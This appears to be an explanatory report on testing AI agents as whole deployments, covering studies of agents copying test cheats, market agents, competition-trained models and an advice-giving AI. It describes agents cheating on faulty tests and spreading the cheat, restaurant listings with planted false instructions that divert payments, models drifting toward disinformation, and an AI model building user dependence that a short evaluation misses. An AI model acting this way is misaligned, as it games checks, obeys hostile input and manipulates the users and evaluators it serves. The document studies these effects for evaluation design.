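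The same experiments also produced several good collective results. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In teams of 256, only 2 of 159 agents cheated when they had no earlier work to copy, so large groups were not a problem in themselves. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

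One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Its good behaviour when working alone carried over to the group, at least in this setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

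### Agents that trade and compete

Agents in a market have different goals, and good results depend on whether their separate choices together produce an efficient outcome. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers could order from agents for 300 restaurants. A customer's gain was the value of the meal minus its price, and the meal had no value unless the restaurant met all the customer's requirements. If a meal is worth $40, buying it for $18 from a suitable restaurant gains the customer $22, but paying $15 to a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $15.

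When search returned the three best-matching restaurants, agents running GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary text search, the leading models did less well but still beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. These results required only good search and agents that asked sensible questions, with no central planner.

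When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few restaurants and tended to accept the first offer they received. In a separate test, agents chose the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors.

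The leading models were barely influenced by a business's position in the search results, unlike the people in the browser experiment on Google. An evaluator who tested only for this familiar bias would have approved these agents and missed a much larger bias.

If businesses noticed the advantage, they might invest in faster replies instead of better food. The simulation could not test this because its agents did not learn from earlier orders. It did test dishonest restaurants that planted false instructions in their descriptions. These instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to those restaurants but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better.

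In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models do learn from competition. They had two small open models each write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between the two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the results of that variant for social media posts.

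| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before training | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Posts with disinformation, after training | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The study's most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training. The study measured five kinds of harmful content in each of two models, and every rate rose except Llama's disinformation rate, which fell. The increases were often slight. Llama's rate of misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Both models had instructions throughout to stay truthful.

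A trained model gained only because its opponent was untrained. If every competitor trained in the same way, each would win about half its contests again, but the extra disinformation would remain. The 100 writers who all switched to provocative posts ended up in a similar position. El and Zou did not simulate every competitor training, so their experiment shows that each competitor has an incentive to train this way but does not measure the effect on a whole market.

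### An adviser whose influence grows

A deployment can also change through one long relationship between an agent and a user. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the user's reliance, the share of decisions in which the user does what the AI advises. After each message,

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds it. An ordinary helpful answer has an η of 0, while a flattering message might have a higher η.

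Suppose a safety team approves an AI at launch on the condition that no message changes the probabilities of the user's actions by more than ε, the rate at which the user currently follows the AI's advice. Every message will pass this check, even as the user's reliance grows, because the limit rises with reliance. If the user follows advice 1% of the time, a message can shift behaviour by at most one percentage point, and if the user follows it 47% of the time, by at most 47 points.

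Whether the AI tries to increase reliance depends on how long its relationship with the user lasts. In Oberman's example, training rewards the AI for the user's approval, and users who rely on it more give it higher ratings. A message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 points now but raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. Reliance does not fade, so this increase adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. Each later round counts for 5% less than the one before.

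In a session of 15 rounds, building dependence in the first round pays off in the other 14:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than the cost of 0.1, so the AI's best strategy is to answer helpfully every time. A 16th round raises the total to about 0.102, which makes building dependence worthwhile. An evaluator who tested only 15-round sessions would find nothing wrong. If the relationship had no end, the AI would build dependence for 64 rounds, until the user followed it in about 47% of decisions.

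Oberman proves that two common safeguards each solve only part of the problem. An externally fixed cap on reliance limits how much more control the user can lose but does not reverse harm already done. Clearing the AI's memory of the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but a user may still come to rely heavily on the AI within one session. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, because a cap limits good advice too, and people often want an assistant to remember them.

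The paper has no data on real users. It assumes that reliance raises approval and that the AI plans perfectly, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. Evaluators can still learn from it that a test should last as long as users' relationships with the product will, and that a safety limit should not depend on a quantity the product can change.

### Designing tests of whole deployments

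Much of this testing can happen before release. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations, and Bansal and colleagues recommend simulating a whole market from search to payment. A developer could combine these by running the real agents with the memory, shared files and reviewers they will have after release, then planting a cheat or a dishonest seller. Such a test cannot show how people will adapt, so the developer also needs a real-world trial.

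Before releasing an agent that orders restaurant meals, a company should publish the outcome it will judge the agent by, such as the average price of a comparable meal for everyone in a town, including people without the agent. It should also state what result would stop the release.

The company should then assign whole towns, because diners in the same town share restaurants. A staged rollout can vary the share of residents who get the agent, with the residents chosen at random. The table gives invented average prices.

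| Share of residents with the agent | Price paid with the agent | Price paid without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $20.00 |
| 50% | $19.75 | $20.75 |
| 100% | $20.50 | – |

In the middle group of towns, the agent seems to save each user $1. But restaurants in those towns have raised their prices, perhaps to pay for faster replies, and people without the agent pay 75 cents more than people in towns where nobody has it. Giving the agent to everyone raises the average price by 50 cents. A comparison within one town would have missed this global treatment effect.

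Small effects require many towns. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × spread / effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation among the units that the company assigns. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's effect on polarization, would need some 17,400 people per group in an ordinary user-randomized experiment without interference. If the company assigns towns whose averages have a spread of 0.1, it needs about 175 towns per group. Measuring every town before the rollout can help. If changes over time have a spread of only 0.05, 44 towns per group are enough.

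The company should also withdraw the agent from some towns, because removing a system may not reverse the effect of introducing it, as the experiment with X's algorithm showed. Vaid found that cheating by agents can also persist after its cause is removed. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not, even though they could no longer see any teammates' work. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing an agent may therefore undo more of the effect than correcting its surroundings, but a company cannot replace users who have forgotten how to manage without the agent.

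Finally, the trial should follow the restaurants as well as the diners. Useful measures include prices, reply times, false claims in menus and the number of restaurants that close. These may change more slowly than orders, so some towns should stay without the agent after the first results.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The closest legal equivalent is the systemic-risk assessment in the European Union's Digital Services Act. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the risks they pose to matters such as elections, public debate, fundamental rights and well-being, including the part their recommender systems play. They must also do this before releasing a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must then reduce the risks, and independent auditors check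 whether they have complied.

The law therefore requires platforms to consider effects on society, which component tests leave out. But it does not make them name a measurable outcome in advance, keep some regions as controls, or track producers, so they can meet much of the requirement with a written argument.

The first reports platforms published, in late 2024, mainly describe risks and list safeguards. Civil-society groups complained that the reports contained little data on whether the safeguards worked and paid too little attention to platform design. Such reports give outsiders little basis for estimating how a ranking affects polarization or well-being.

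The duty to assess risks before release has had a clearer effect. In 2024, TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU. The duty stopped a feature that might have been addictive without anyone having to measure whether it was. The law also lets approved researchers request platforms' data, which could eventually support better estimates.

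### Costs and objections

Testing whole deployments is slow, and developers release models quickly. In early December, Gray Swan's four newest model reports all dated from a single week in November. A company might replace a model before a six-month trial ends. It could instead test features that outlast a model, such as how long agents keep memories or whether they see each other's work. But some tests would need repeating, because Srinivasan and colleagues found that the gap between teams and single agents varied greatly between models. Experiments with agents alone are much quicker, and Vaid is the sole author of a paper on one with 20,111 agents.

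Tests of single models also remain essential for direct harms. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. If agents work separately and meet tasks like those in Gray Swan's test, the total harm is the cheating rate multiplied by the number of runs. In a million runs, a model with a rate of 0.8% would cheat about 8,000 times, and one with a rate of 62.8% about 628,000 times. Choosing between them doesn't require a trial across towns. The multiplication fails when one agent's cheating changes what the others do.

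The comparison with recommender systems may also mislead. Most experiments on feeds found little or no effect on political attitudes, so they give little reason to expect large hidden harms from agents. Agent experiments found much larger effects, but the researchers designed most of those tasks to create a conflict or an opportunity to cheat. Agents may also be easier to correct than a society of people. A developer can give one agent responsibility for safety, add a warning to a shared chat or replace every copy of a model, then rerun the same test to see whether the change worked.
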